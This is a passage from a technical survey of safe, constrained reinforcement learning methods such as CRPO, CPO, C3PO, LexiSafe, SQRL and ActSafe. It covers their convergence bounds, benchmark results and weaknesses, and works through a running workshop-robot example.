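The main theorem covers finite problems in which the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action. With high probability, both the reward gap $J(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J(\pi_{\text{out}})]$ and the violation $\mathbb{E}[C_i(\pi_{\text{out}})]-d_i$ are at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the policy drawn from the list and $\pi^*$ is the best feasible policy. This holds from any starting policy, with a step size and tolerance that both shrink like $1/\sqrt T$. Each update also needs roughly $T$ steps of value estimation, so halving the error takes four times as many updates and 16 times as many estimation steps.

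The theorem doesn't assume Slater's condition. It needs only one feasible policy, so it applies even when the limit is the lowest attainable cost.

The proof tracks how far the current policy $\pi_t$ is from $\pi^*$. Let $D_t$ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over the states that $\pi^*$ visits. A reward step satisfies

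$$\alpha\,[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)]\le D_t-D_{t+1}+e,$$

and a step on cost $i$ satisfies

$$\alpha\,[C_i(\pi_t)-C_i(\pi^*)]\le D_t-D_{t+1}+e,$$

where $e$ covers the errors from finite steps and imperfect estimates. CRPO takes a cost step only when $C_i(\pi_t)$ is above the limit by about $\eta$, while $\pi^*$ is within the limit. The left side is then at least about $\alpha\eta$, so every cost step brings the policy closer to $\pi^*$ by at least that much, apart from the errors. Adding up all $T$ updates gives

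$$\alpha\sum_{\text{passed}}[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)]+\alpha\eta\,N_{\text{cost}}\le D_0+Te,$$

where $N_{\text{cost}}$ is the number of cost steps. The tolerance is large enough for $\tfrac12\alpha\eta T$ to cover the whole right side.

If at least half the updates passed the check, dividing by the number that passed shows that their average reward gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$. If fewer than half passed, the cost steps alone exceed the right side, so the first sum must be negative. The policies that passed then earn more than $\pi^*$ on average, which is possible because the tolerance lets them exceed the limit slightly. This happens with the robot, where only one update in eleven passes, but the policies that pass eventually earn almost 7.2, compared with 7 for the best feasible policy.

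The bound on the violation follows from the check, since every policy on the list has an estimated cost within $\eta$ of the limit. The published proof averages the estimation errors as if at least half the updates had passed the check, which may not be true in the other case. But the proof also bounds each estimation error separately, and these bounds are enough to complete the argument.

The constants in CRPO's bounds are very large. Consider a problem with 100 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.99$, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step. Starting from a uniformly random policy, CRPO needs about 14 million updates before the reward bound falls below 100, the highest possible return. At that point the prescribed tolerance is about 89, while the highest possible cumulative cost is also 100. The reward bound reaches 1 only after about 140 billion updates.

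A second theorem covers two-layer neural networks, with an additional error that shrinks like $m^{-1/8}$ in the network's width $m$. Halving that error takes a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues point out that the violation shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, faster than the $1/T^{1/4}$ in an earlier analysis of a primal-dual method. Both rates are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that CRPO is faster in practice.

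### Which policy to keep

The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the list, which can be very different from the final policy. In the robot's final cycle, ten of every eleven policies fail the check. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point and keeps the latest policy will usually get one that exceeds the limit plus the tolerance. A smaller step size reduces the excess but doesn't make such policies less common. Guarantees for the last iterate need different methods, which a later section describes.

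The guarantee is also weaker for reward than for the constraint. The reward guarantee applies only to the average across the list, which includes policies from early in training. For the robot, the first entry is the even three-way mix, which earns 5.33. But if the estimates are accurate, every policy on the list is close to meeting the limit, so an engineer who saves the whole list can keep the policy with the highest estimated reward instead of drawing one at random.

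Accurate estimates can require many trips. Suppose the robot estimates its collision chance from 100 trips before each update. A policy with a true collision chance of 0.26 would then pass the 0.22 check about one time in five. Reducing the standard error to 0.01, half the tolerance, takes about 1,600 trips per update. Some policies will also get onto the list by luck, so the chosen policy is worth testing again on new trips.

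### Cartpole and Acrobot

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual baseline on two simulated control tasks, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, for up to 200 steps. It incurs a cost for entering any of five bands along the track, and another for letting the pole tilt by more than 6 degrees. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height and incurs costs for applying torque while the links swing in certain directions.

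Both methods used a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an optimiser that limits how far each update can change the policy. Averaged over ten random seeds, CRPO brought its costs below the limits much faster than the primal-dual method and then kept them almost exactly at the limits. The primal-dual method also ended within the limits, but it tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely during training and earned less reward. TRPO without constraints earned the most reward but violated the limits.

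Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly CRPO switches. CRPO stops reducing cost as soon as the policy passes the check, whereas a multiplier that has grown during a violation takes time to fall. The baseline's multiplier also started at zero, so its training began as if there were no constraints, which probably explains part of its slow correction.

CRPO was easier to tune than the baseline. In Acrobot, its learning curves were almost identical for tolerances from 0.5 to 10. The baseline was very sensitive to the step size for its multiplier, and the best step size was ten times larger in Cartpole than in Acrobot. This is useful evidence for a method with few settings, but it comes from two small tasks and one competing algorithm. The networks also have one more hidden layer than the theorem covers.

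### Starting outside the limits

CRPO can start from an unsafe policy because it can always take a step to reduce the cost. Methods that build the limit into every update need another way to bring an unsafe policy within it.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a widely used method of this kind. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those close to the current policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In its exact form, the method keeps every policy feasible as long as the first one is. That version takes very small steps, so the practical algorithm uses approximations that allow larger steps but can let the policy exceed the limit.

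When that happens, the algorithm takes a recovery step. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), which extends the approach to several agents, gives the formula for one constraint:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

Here $b$ is the gradient of the cost, $H$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy, and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed per update. The square root makes the step as large as $\delta$ allows, and a search reduces $\beta$ if the step turns out to be too large. If the robot starts by going fast 80% of the time and carefully otherwise, and $\delta=0.01$, nine full steps bring it within the limit of 0.2.

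This is essentially CRPO's cost step with TRPO as the optimiser. Unlike CRPO's, CPO's reward step also takes the limit into account, so the policy should need to recover less often. Even so, when Milosevic and colleagues ran CPO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, its average final cost exceeded the limit on five, though only slightly on two.

An unsafe start can also leave the ordinary CPO update with no solution, because every policy close enough to the current one may exceed the limit. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hard limit in each update with a penalty for exceeding it, so the update always has a solution. With a large enough penalty, the total violation provably never increases from any starting policy. Once the policy is within the limits, it stays there and its reward never falls.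 These guarantees hold for an exact version of the update. As in CPO, the practical algorithm uses an approximation to take larger steps, and its guarantee allows some violation.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) aim to move the policy gradually toward the feasible set instead of reaching it in one step. Their method first computes an improved policy without the restrictions of a neural network, by solving a problem that is guaranteed to bring the policy closer to the feasible set, and then trains the network to imitate the result. They prove that methods of this kind converge to the safe set, and report that even the simplest version matches or beats highly tuned alternatives.

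This works well only if the imitation is accurate. Suppose each round halves the robot's excess cost, but imperfect imitation adds 0.01 back. An initial excess of 0.3 falls to 0.16, then 0.09, and levels off at 0.02. Mattick and colleagues say the gradual approach helps most early in training, before the policy has learned where the limits are.

### Barriers that recede

Barrier methods keep the policy away from the limit by adding a term that becomes infinitely bad there. A common choice is to maximise

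$$J(\pi)+\beta\log\big(d-C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start from a feasible policy. The barrier also changes which policy is best. With $\beta=0.5$ and a limit of 0.2, the robot's best policy has a cost of 0.15 and a reward of 6.5 instead of 7. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this loss of reward but lets the policy move closer to the limit early in training.

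C-TRPO, the earlier algorithm whose recovery mode the first section described, avoids the loss with a moving barrier. At each update, it measures the change in cost relative to the remaining budget, $b=d-C(\pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The policy can therefore get arbitrarily close to the limit, but in ever smaller steps.

Central Path PPO, or C3PO, is a simpler version that also works outside the limit. Milosevic and colleagues define its objective as

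$$\Delta J-\kappa\max\big(0,\ \Delta C-\min(b,\,wb)\big),$$

where $\Delta J$ and $\Delta C$ are the predicted changes in reward and cost, $\kappa$ is the penalty and $w$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. While the policy is feasible, each update can use up to a fraction $w$ of the remaining budget without penalty. With their setting of $w=0.05$, a robot that starts with the careful policy and keeps to this allowance needs at least 14 updates to use half its remaining budget and 45 to use 90% of it.

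If the policy is over the limit, $b$ is negative and the penalty applies to any excess the update doesn't remove. C3PO therefore doesn't need a separate recovery mode. Reward always stays in the objective, and safety comes first only if the penalty is large enough.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that if the penalty $\kappa$ exceeds the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained update, the penalised update has the same solutions. The theorem covers a single idealised update, so it doesn't guarantee that a whole training run converges. The required penalty also depends on the problem. Their experiments used $\kappa=30$, which is enough for the robot when the limit is 0.2, because the multiplier is then 10. When the limit is 0.05, the multiplier is 60, so with $\kappa=30$ the robot would do best by always being careful, which incurs twice the permitted cost.

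On the same eight tasks, with five random seeds each, C3PO's average final cost was within the limit of 25 on six. It was 53 on a car-driving task and 38 on a navigation task. On the other tasks, its cost was often well below the limit. In one racing task, C3PO got a reward of 25.9 at a cost of 5, while C-TRPO got 29.5 at a cost of 20. C3PO did better on a task that involved pushing an object, where it got a reward of 4.5 within the limit and none of the other algorithms shown averaged more than 1.

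### Improving safety and reward in the same step

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, proposed a method that improves both objectives at every step where they conflict. It starts by learning a risk function $F$, which predicts future violations:

$$F(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,(1-u(s))\,\mathbb{E}[F(s')].$$

The number $u(s)$ is zero if state $s$ is safe and rises towards 1 as the violation becomes more severe. In the simplest case, where every violation counts as 1 and the outcome is certain, $F$ equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. At $\gamma=0.99$, the risk is 0.37 when the violation is 100 steps away and 0.90 when it is ten steps away, so the signal gets stronger before a violation occurs.

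If the gradients for raising reward and reducing risk point more than 90° apart, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other. It then adds the results, weighted to contribute equally. In the earlier two-parameter example, the reward gradient was $(-3,4)$ and the safety gradient was $(1,0)$. Removing the opposing parts gives $(0,4)$ and $(0.64,0.48)$, and the weighted sum is $(0.53,1.07)$. A step of size 0.4 in this direction moves the parameters from $(0,0)$ to $(0.21,0.43)$. This raises the reward, $-3x+4y$, by 1.07 and the safety score, $x-y^2/2$, by 0.12. Without the curvature term $y^2/2$, the safety score would have risen by 0.21.

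Hao and colleagues prove that such a step improves both objectives if it is small enough, however strongly the gradients conflict. If the gradients are also exact and every local minimum of the risk function is a global minimum, risk comes within a chosen margin of its lowest level after finitely many steps and stays there. Training then reaches a policy at which no small change improves reward without increasing risk. The proof assumes a deterministic environment.

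This target is close to the lowest attainable risk, unlike the cost limit in CRPO and CPO. It suits tasks where a useful policy can avoid all violations. The workshop robot's risk is lowest when it idles, so the guarantee implies that it will end up doing almost nothing. The method cannot take on more risk, even when that risk would be acceptable.

In an emergency-braking task, the resulting policy stopped safely from all 15 test starts, and its driving cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. CPO was also safe but averaged 39% above the optimum, while the other three methods violated the stopping condition from at least one start. Hao and colleagues also tested the method on four navigation tasks with five random seeds each, and it had the lowest average violation rate in three. In one car task, it had violations in 0.48% of episodes and earned about 7% less return than the highest-earning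 method, which had violations in 6.56%. In a racing task, it had the lowest violation rate, 4.5%, but earned less than CPO, whose rate was 26%. CPO is designed to use up a cost allowance, so comparing violation rates puts it at a disadvantage.

### Softening the switch

CRPO cycles at the limit because each reward step ignores how close the policy is to a violation. Milosevic and colleagues argue that oscillating around the limit, or reaching it too early, can leave a neural-network policy stuck at a poor local optimum. In their experiments, Lagrangian methods oscillated around the limit without gaining any final reward. This suggests that approaching the limit gradually can help reward as well as safety.

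One remedy is to blend the two steps. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025) combine the reward and cost gradients at every update. They choose the weights to achieve a fixed fraction of the best available cost reduction, and the rest of the step goes towards improving reward. They designed the method for limits of zero cost, where a switching method might use nearly all its updates to reduce cost.

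Another remedy, which Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) propose in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, is to give the policy a small bonus for being under the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus levels off well below the limit to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. They state that the method still finds the constrained optimum if the penalty weight is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier. For the robot, this isn't true when the weight exceeds the multiplier. With a weight of 20, twice the multiplier, and a bonus that levels off at 0.05, the robot settles at a cost of about 0.165 and gets a reward of 6.65 instead of 7. The margin of safety may justify the lost reward, but the designer should expect the loss.

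Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, soften the switch separately for each situation. Their starting point is a hard rule that trains on cost at every step of a trip that is followed by a violation and on reward at all the others. They argue that this makes the gradients noisy. Instead, they multiply the reward value of each action by

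$$\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_i Q_{C_i}(s,a)\Big),$$

where $Q_{C_i}$ is a safety critic's estimate of future violations. Reward thus counts for less as the predicted danger rises. With $\kappa=3$, the robot's reward falls from 6 to 4.4 for careful and from 10 to 2.2 for fast, so careful looks better. With $\kappa=1$, the values are 5.4 and 6.1, and fast still looks better. The right $\kappa$ therefore depends on the task, much like a fixed weight on cost.

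Zhou and colleagues combined this with Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when a safety critic predicts danger. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot avoids obstacles, suppression with $\kappa=3$ reduced collisions by 33% and reward by 5%. With $\kappa=1$, collisions fell by 55%, which is unexpected because a smaller $\kappa$ should suppress reward less. In simulated driving, collisions fell by two-thirds and reward by a third, but these results come from only three random seeds. On a company's own driving data, a variant reduced collisions by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone.

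All these methods depend on estimating danger well, which gets harder as the policy becomes safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, and prove that their bound on the error in estimating which states are safe grows as violations become rarer in the training data. CRPO's check has a similar weakness. If the robot's collision chance is 0.001 per trip, about 37% of batches of 1,000 trips contain no collisions. A check based only on such a batch would pass the policy even if the limit were 0.0005, and the next update would raise reward.

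## Can safety be learned before the task, from recorded data or in simulation?

The constraint-switching robot in the last section learns what is dangerous by colliding with things. If it spent 1,600 trips checking each policy, its first 30 updates would involve more than 10,000 collisions. Designers can avoid having these collisions in the workshop by completing the safety stage before the robot starts its real task, using either recordings of past behaviour or practice in a simulator or laboratory where collisions do little harm. The robot must then retain what it learned about safety while it learns the task.

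### Learning from a recording

LexiSafe, the two-phase method introduced in the first section, learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and costs. A different policy, called the behaviour policy, generated this data. Because the agent never acts during training, it can't check its value estimates against what actually happens. If the dataset contains no fast trips through a narrow doorway, the Q-function can be badly wrong about them, and a policy trained to choose the actions with the best Q-values will tend to choose ones that the Q-function wrongly rates as good.

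To avoid this, Yang and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, an existing method that evaluates only actions that appear in the data. It trains a Q-network and a value network for reward, and LexiSafe adds another pair for cost. Each value network fits the Q-values of the recorded actions using a squared error that gives Q-values above the estimate a weight of 0.7 and those below it a weight of 0.3. Suppose the recording contains the workshop robot's three actions equally often, with costs of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Their average cost is 0.2, but the weighted fit gives 0.29. The weighting therefore makes the cost estimates cautious, as Yang and colleagues intend.

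The first phase trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that cost less than the value estimate. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[-\exp(-\beta_c A^c(s,a))\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $A^c$ is the cost advantage and $\beta_c$ controls how strongly the weights favour cheap actions. This is advantage-weighted regression. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the solution is the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ with its probabilities reweighted:

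$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_b(a\mid s)\exp(-\beta_c A^c(s,a)).$$

At $\beta_c=1$, the robot would idle 40% of the time, go carefully 36% and go fast 24%, with a cost of 0.16. At $\beta_c=5$, the cost would fall to 0.06. The first phase therefore makes the recorded behaviour safer without always choosing the safest action.

The second phase continues training the same network, but with the weights

$$\exp\big(\beta_r A^r(s,a)-\lambda A^c(s,a)\big),$$

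where $A^r$ is the reward advantage and $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. (The printed loss for this phase lacks a minus sign, and taken literally it would teach the policy to avoid good actions.)

### What stops the network from forgetting

A network trained on a new objective can lose what it learned on the old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues assume that the network remains safe when reward training begins, and they add the $\lambda$ term to help it do so.

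The final policy's safety probably comes mostly from the $\lambda$ term, not from the first phase. The solution of the second phase is the behaviour policy reweighted by the expression above, and it doesn't depend on where the phase starts. With $\beta_r=1$ and no multiplier, the robot ends up going fast 98% of the time, however safe it was after the first phase. With a multiplier of about 12.7, it ends up close to the 75/25 mix that is best under a cost limit of 0.2. If the second phase is short, the network may keep some of the safer behaviour it learned in the first, but a long second phase will erase it unless $\lambda$ is large enough.

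The multiplier therefore has to track the current policy's cost, but Yang and colleagues suggest estimating that cost from a random batch of the recorded data. Unless the estimate corrects for the difference between the two policies, it measures the behaviour policy's cost instead. The average cost in the robot's recording is 0.2. With a limit of 0.3, the multiplier would stay at zero while the robot learned to go fast, at a cost of 0.49. With a limit of 0.1, the multiplier would keep rising however safe the robot became. The version of LexiSafe for several costs uses the value network's predictions instead, but that network also learns only from recorded actions.

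It is also unclear how separate the phases are. The text describes reward training as fine-tuning a network that has already learned safety, but both printed algorithms run every phase inside each gradient step. Cost and reward steps then alternate throughout training, and the policy settles where they cancel out, so neither objective has priority. With equal step sizes and $\lambda=12.7$, the robot would go carefully 62% of the time, go fast 25% and idle 13%. The driving results described below show distinct phases, so those runs probably trained one phase at a time.

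### Twelve tasks and five baselines

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for offline safe reinforcement learning. They used five tasks from Safety Gym, in which simulated robots run or swim under a speed constraint, and seven from Bullet Safety Gym, in which balls, cars, drones and ant-like robots follow a track or a circle. They trained five agents per task and tested them over 250 episodes in total.

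Among the baselines, BC-Safe imitates only the safe trajectories, COptiDICE estimates how often a new policy would visit each recorded situation, CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, FISOR imposes hard constraints, and LSPC-O trains separate models for safety and reward. The table gives cost as a fraction of the limit, so any value below 1 is within the limit.

| Method | Reward, Safety Gym | Cost, Safety Gym | Reward, Bullet | Cost, Bullet | Tasks within the limit |
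|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 9 of 12 |
| COptiDICE | 0.51 | 2.62 | 0.53 | 2.32 | 4 of 12 |
| CPQ | −0.08 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 7 of 12 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 12 of 12 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 12 of 12 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 12 of 12 |

The BC-Safe costs are averages of its results on the individual tasks. The paper reports 0.14 and 0.94 instead, which don't match those results.

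LexiSafe earned the highest average reward in both groups and stayed within the limit on every task. LSPC-O also stayed within every limit, with a lower cost than LexiSafe on 11 of the 12 tasks. On the Safety Gym tasks, LexiSafe's reward was 0.02 higher than LSPC-O's, but its cost was more than four times as high. Yang and colleagues say that the exact cost doesn't matter once it is below the limit, which is the right standard for a CMDP. Under a strict lexicographic order, though, LexiSafe would lose to both LSPC-O and FISOR. LexiSafe also came close to the limit on some tasks. On the swimming task, its average cost was 0.92 of the limit, so individual episodes may well have exceeded it.

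### Crashes and speeding, in either order

The version for several costs, LexiSafe-MC, adds a phase for each cost. Yang and colleagues tested it on recorded data from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with one cost for crashes and another for speeding. When training addressed the crash cost first, that cost fell while the speed cost stayed relatively high. The speed cost then fell while the crash cost stayed below its limit, and finally the reward rose with both costs within their limits. When the order was reversed, the speed cost fell first and the crash cost second.

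The order of the constraints affected the path of training, but both constraints held at the end in either order. The test doesn't show what the method does when the constraints conflict, which is when ranking them matters most.

The LexiSafe paper also compares LexiSafe-MC with implicit Q-learning on a weighted sum of reward and costs, with the weight on speeding fixed at 1 and the weight on crashes set to 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. None of these settings produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce crashes. This illustrates the tuning problem described earlier. The exponential in advantage-weighted regression may have made it worse, because a very large weight can let a handful of recorded actions dominate training.

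However, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of ordering. LexiSafe-MC's reward phase also weights the costs against the reward, but with multipliers that change during training. A run with those multipliers but without the earlier cost phases would show how much the cost phases contribute, and Yang and colleagues don't report one.

### What the theorems leave out

The first LexiSafe theorem bounds the cost of the policy at the end of the first phase, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

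$$C(\pi_{\text{safe}})\;\le\; d+O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{B\,p\,L}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $c_{\max}$ the largest cost per step, $p$ the number of network parameters, $L$ the number of layers and $N$ the number of recorded steps. The constant $B$ measures coverage, in that no policy under consideration may visit any state and action more than $B$ times as often as the behaviour policy did. The second theorem uses the same expression, with the largest reward in place of the largest cost, to bound how far the final policy's reward falls below the optimum. A third theorem combines the two bounds to give the amount of data needed for a given accuracy.

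None of the theorems bounds the final policy's cost, so they don't rule out forgetting, the main risk of training in two phases. Suppose the limit on the workshop robot's collision chance is 0.2, and the first phase teaches it to idle while the second teaches it always to go fast. The idle policy satisfies the first theorem. The fast policy satisfies the second because it earns 10, more than the 7 earned by the best feasible policy. Yet the trained robot has a collision chance of 0.5.

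The proof of the first theorem also has a gap. It splits the disadvantage of the learned policy's actions into an estimated part and the estimation errors, then drops the estimated part without explanation. The remaining terms imply that, with perfect estimates, every policy would have the same cost, so a policy that goes fast would be as safe as one that idles. The step would be valid for a policy that always chose the action with the lowest estimated cost, but advantage-weighted regression is designed to keep the policy closer to the data. The second proof uses the same argument.

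Even if the proofs were repaired, the bounds would be far too loose to use. At the paper's discount factor of 0.995, the bounds would require about $10^{14}$ recorded steps to bring the error down to 1 for a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters. This estimate assumes perfect coverage and costs of at most 1 per step, and it ignores constants and logarithms. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose for deep networks and that the coverage constant is hard to check in practice.

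The coverage assumption also requires the recorded data to include dangerous behavior. A recording of flawless driving contains little information about the situations ten steps before a crash. Learning from recorded data spares the agent from causing new harm, but it relies on harm that already happened, either while someone else was in control or in a simulator.

### Carrying over a sense of danger

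With a simulator or padded laboratory, the agent can make its own mistakes in practice, then carry over a policy, a way of predicting danger, or both to the real task. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) carries over both. Its method needs a practice environment that tolerates failures and a signal that marks failure states, such as a robot having fallen, but it doesn't need a description of what leads to them.

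During practice, the agent learns a safety critic:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. This is similar to the risk function of Hao and colleagues, but it scores each action. The agent rejects any action that scores above a threshold $\epsilon$ and picks from the rest. In practice, it favours actions just below the threshold so that the critic learns where the boundary lies. The critic learns from recent trips made under this restriction, since data from an untrained policy would make almost every action look dangerous.

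In the new task, the agent starts from the practised policy and keeps rejecting actions that the critic scores as too risky. If no sampled action passes, it takes the one with the lowest risk score. Because the critic is a separate network, it can still filter actions while the policy changes to earn more reward.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method, called SQRL, on three simulated tasks and measured failures while the agent learned the new task:

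- In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in 1% of the time.
- A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, compared with about three times as often without the critic.
- A robotic hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube learned to turn it further. It dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an agent without the critic earned more reward.

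They prove that every policy during the second stage keeps its discounted failure probability below $\epsilon$. The proof assumes a perfect critic and practice data that covers everything the agent later encounters, and they state that they do not make these assumptions in the experiments.

Because the critic's score is discounted, it can be far below the actual chance of failure. With the default settings of $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps scores only 0.08, so the action is allowed. A robot with a 4.7% chance of falling at every step would also pass, though it would almost certainly fall within 100 steps. The theorem excludes this second case by assuming that an action's chance of leading straight to failure is either zero or above $\epsilon$. Real robots don't satisfy that assumption, so a designer should judge the method by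 its measured failure rates.

### A guide for an unknown task

Sometimes the task is unknown during safety training. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), a different group from LexiSafe's, train a "safe guide" without any task reward. It learns only from costs and a bonus for moving further at each step. A guide trained without the bonus was also safe but covered much less ground, and the agent that later learned from it needed more interactions to find a good policy.

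The guide remains safe in the real task if that task has the same actions as the practice task, its cost limit is at least as high, and there is a mapping from real states to practice states that preserves every action's expected cost. In the experiments, the mapping ignores the sensor readings for the goal. In a workshop, a mapping could easily fail to preserve expected cost. If the robot practises with an empty tray and a full one lengthens its braking distance, the same action in what looks like the same state is more dangerous when the tray is full.

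Once the task is known, a second policy, the student, learns to solve it. Its reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s),$$

where $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier on cost. Suppose the guide goes carefully half the time and fast 1% of the time. At $\beta=2$, the second term reduces the robot's reward from 6 to 4.6 for going carefully and from 10 to 0.8 for going fast. As the student becomes safer, $\beta$ falls and the student can depart from the guide. The student also starts each episode in control, but the guide takes over after the first cost and keeps control until the episode ends.

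This protects against repeated incidents but allows the first one. The safety criterion is correspondingly mild. It allowed an average of 5, 8 and 25 unsafe interactions per episode in three simulated navigation tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The method stayed within these limits throughout training. The only other method that did so used an expert already trained on the real task.

The same experiments contain some of the best evidence on forgetting. Yang and colleagues first trained two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of the soft actor-critic algorithm, safely with the movement bonus in place of the task reward. When they continued training on the real task, the safe start did not make learning safer, and it sometimes made the results worse. Forgetting may not explain all of this, because the actor-critic agent also carried over a Q-function for the wrong reward,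 but CPO had the same difficulty. Further training can make a safe policy unsafe, so something else has to keep it safe, such as a multiplier, a safety critic or a guide that can take over.

### Why learning has to start from something safe

An agent that must be safe from its first real action needs to already know at least one safe policy. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) explicitly assumes this, because guaranteeing safety is unrealistic without any prior knowledge of the system. The paper suggests getting the first safe policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations.

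ActSafe starts from this set of policies and learns a model of the environment that includes estimates of its own uncertainty. It adds a policy to the set if that policy is close enough to one already there that even the worst plausible outcome stays within the limit. During the first stage, the agent ignores reward and tries the safe policies whose outcomes it is least sure about. This reduces the model's uncertainty, which allows more policies to be added. In the second stage, the agent maximises reward using only policies in the set.

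The earlier robot with a continuous speed $v$ and a collision chance of $0.5v^2$ shows how this can work. Suppose the collision chance must stay at or below 0.2, and the robot knows only that standing still is safe and that the collision chance rises by at most 0.1 for each 0.1 of speed. It can safely try speeds up to 0.2. After learning that the collision chance at 0.2 is only 0.02, it can go up to 0.38, then 0.51, then 0.58, approaching the true maximum safe speed of 0.63. An agent that looked only for reward might never gather the information it needs to try higher speeds. But even with that information, the agent can't reach a safe policy that is too different from the known ones, however good it is.

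As and colleagues prove that with high probability the policy used in every episode meets the limit, and that the final policy is nearly the best within the reachable set. The proof assumes smooth dynamics of a known complexity, Gaussian noise and a known cost function. The prescribed number of exploration episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

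In two small control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty incurred some cost but earned more reward. For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues had to relax the assumption of a safe start, because a randomly initialised network isn't safe. The agent first collected 200,000 steps of data, about 4% of its training, with no safety requirement. After that it violated the constraints much less than the other methods, though it still violated them sometimes.

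The researchers also replaced this warm-up with 300,000 steps in a simulated environment, then changed the robot's motors and the floor's damping to imitate a move to the real world. Safety did not always carry over when they removed either the allowance for model uncertainty or the barrier method that enforces the constraint. The allowance sometimes reduced reward, so the agent loses more reward to caution when the simulator is less accurate.

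### Bringing a set of candidate policies

Improving on a safe starting policy can be slow. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) use the simulator to learn both a safe starting policy and candidates for improving on it. They assume that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and that one policy meets the constraint on all of them with a margin $\xi$. The first stage finds such a policy and a near-optimal policy for each task in a representative set.

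In the real task, the agent begins with the safe policy and selects the candidate with the highest predicted reward. It then uses the candidate for a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and the safe policy for the rest. If the observed rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions, it discards the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise it raises $\alpha$.

Suppose the robot's safe policy is always to be careful, which gives a collision chance of 0.1 per trip, and the limit is 0.2. Before any trials, a candidate policy might crash on every trip, so the robot can use it on at most 11% of trips. Once trials show that the candidate's collision chance is at most 0.3, the robot can use it on half of its trips. As this upper estimate falls toward 0.2, the share rises toward 100%.

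Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture meets the limit, but the limit applies to an average over trips. On the 11% of early trips that use the candidate, the robot runs an unproven policy from start to finish. It would matter to people in the workshop whether a bad candidate scratches a trolley or injures someone.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of real interactions needed is

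$$\frac{M}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5},$$

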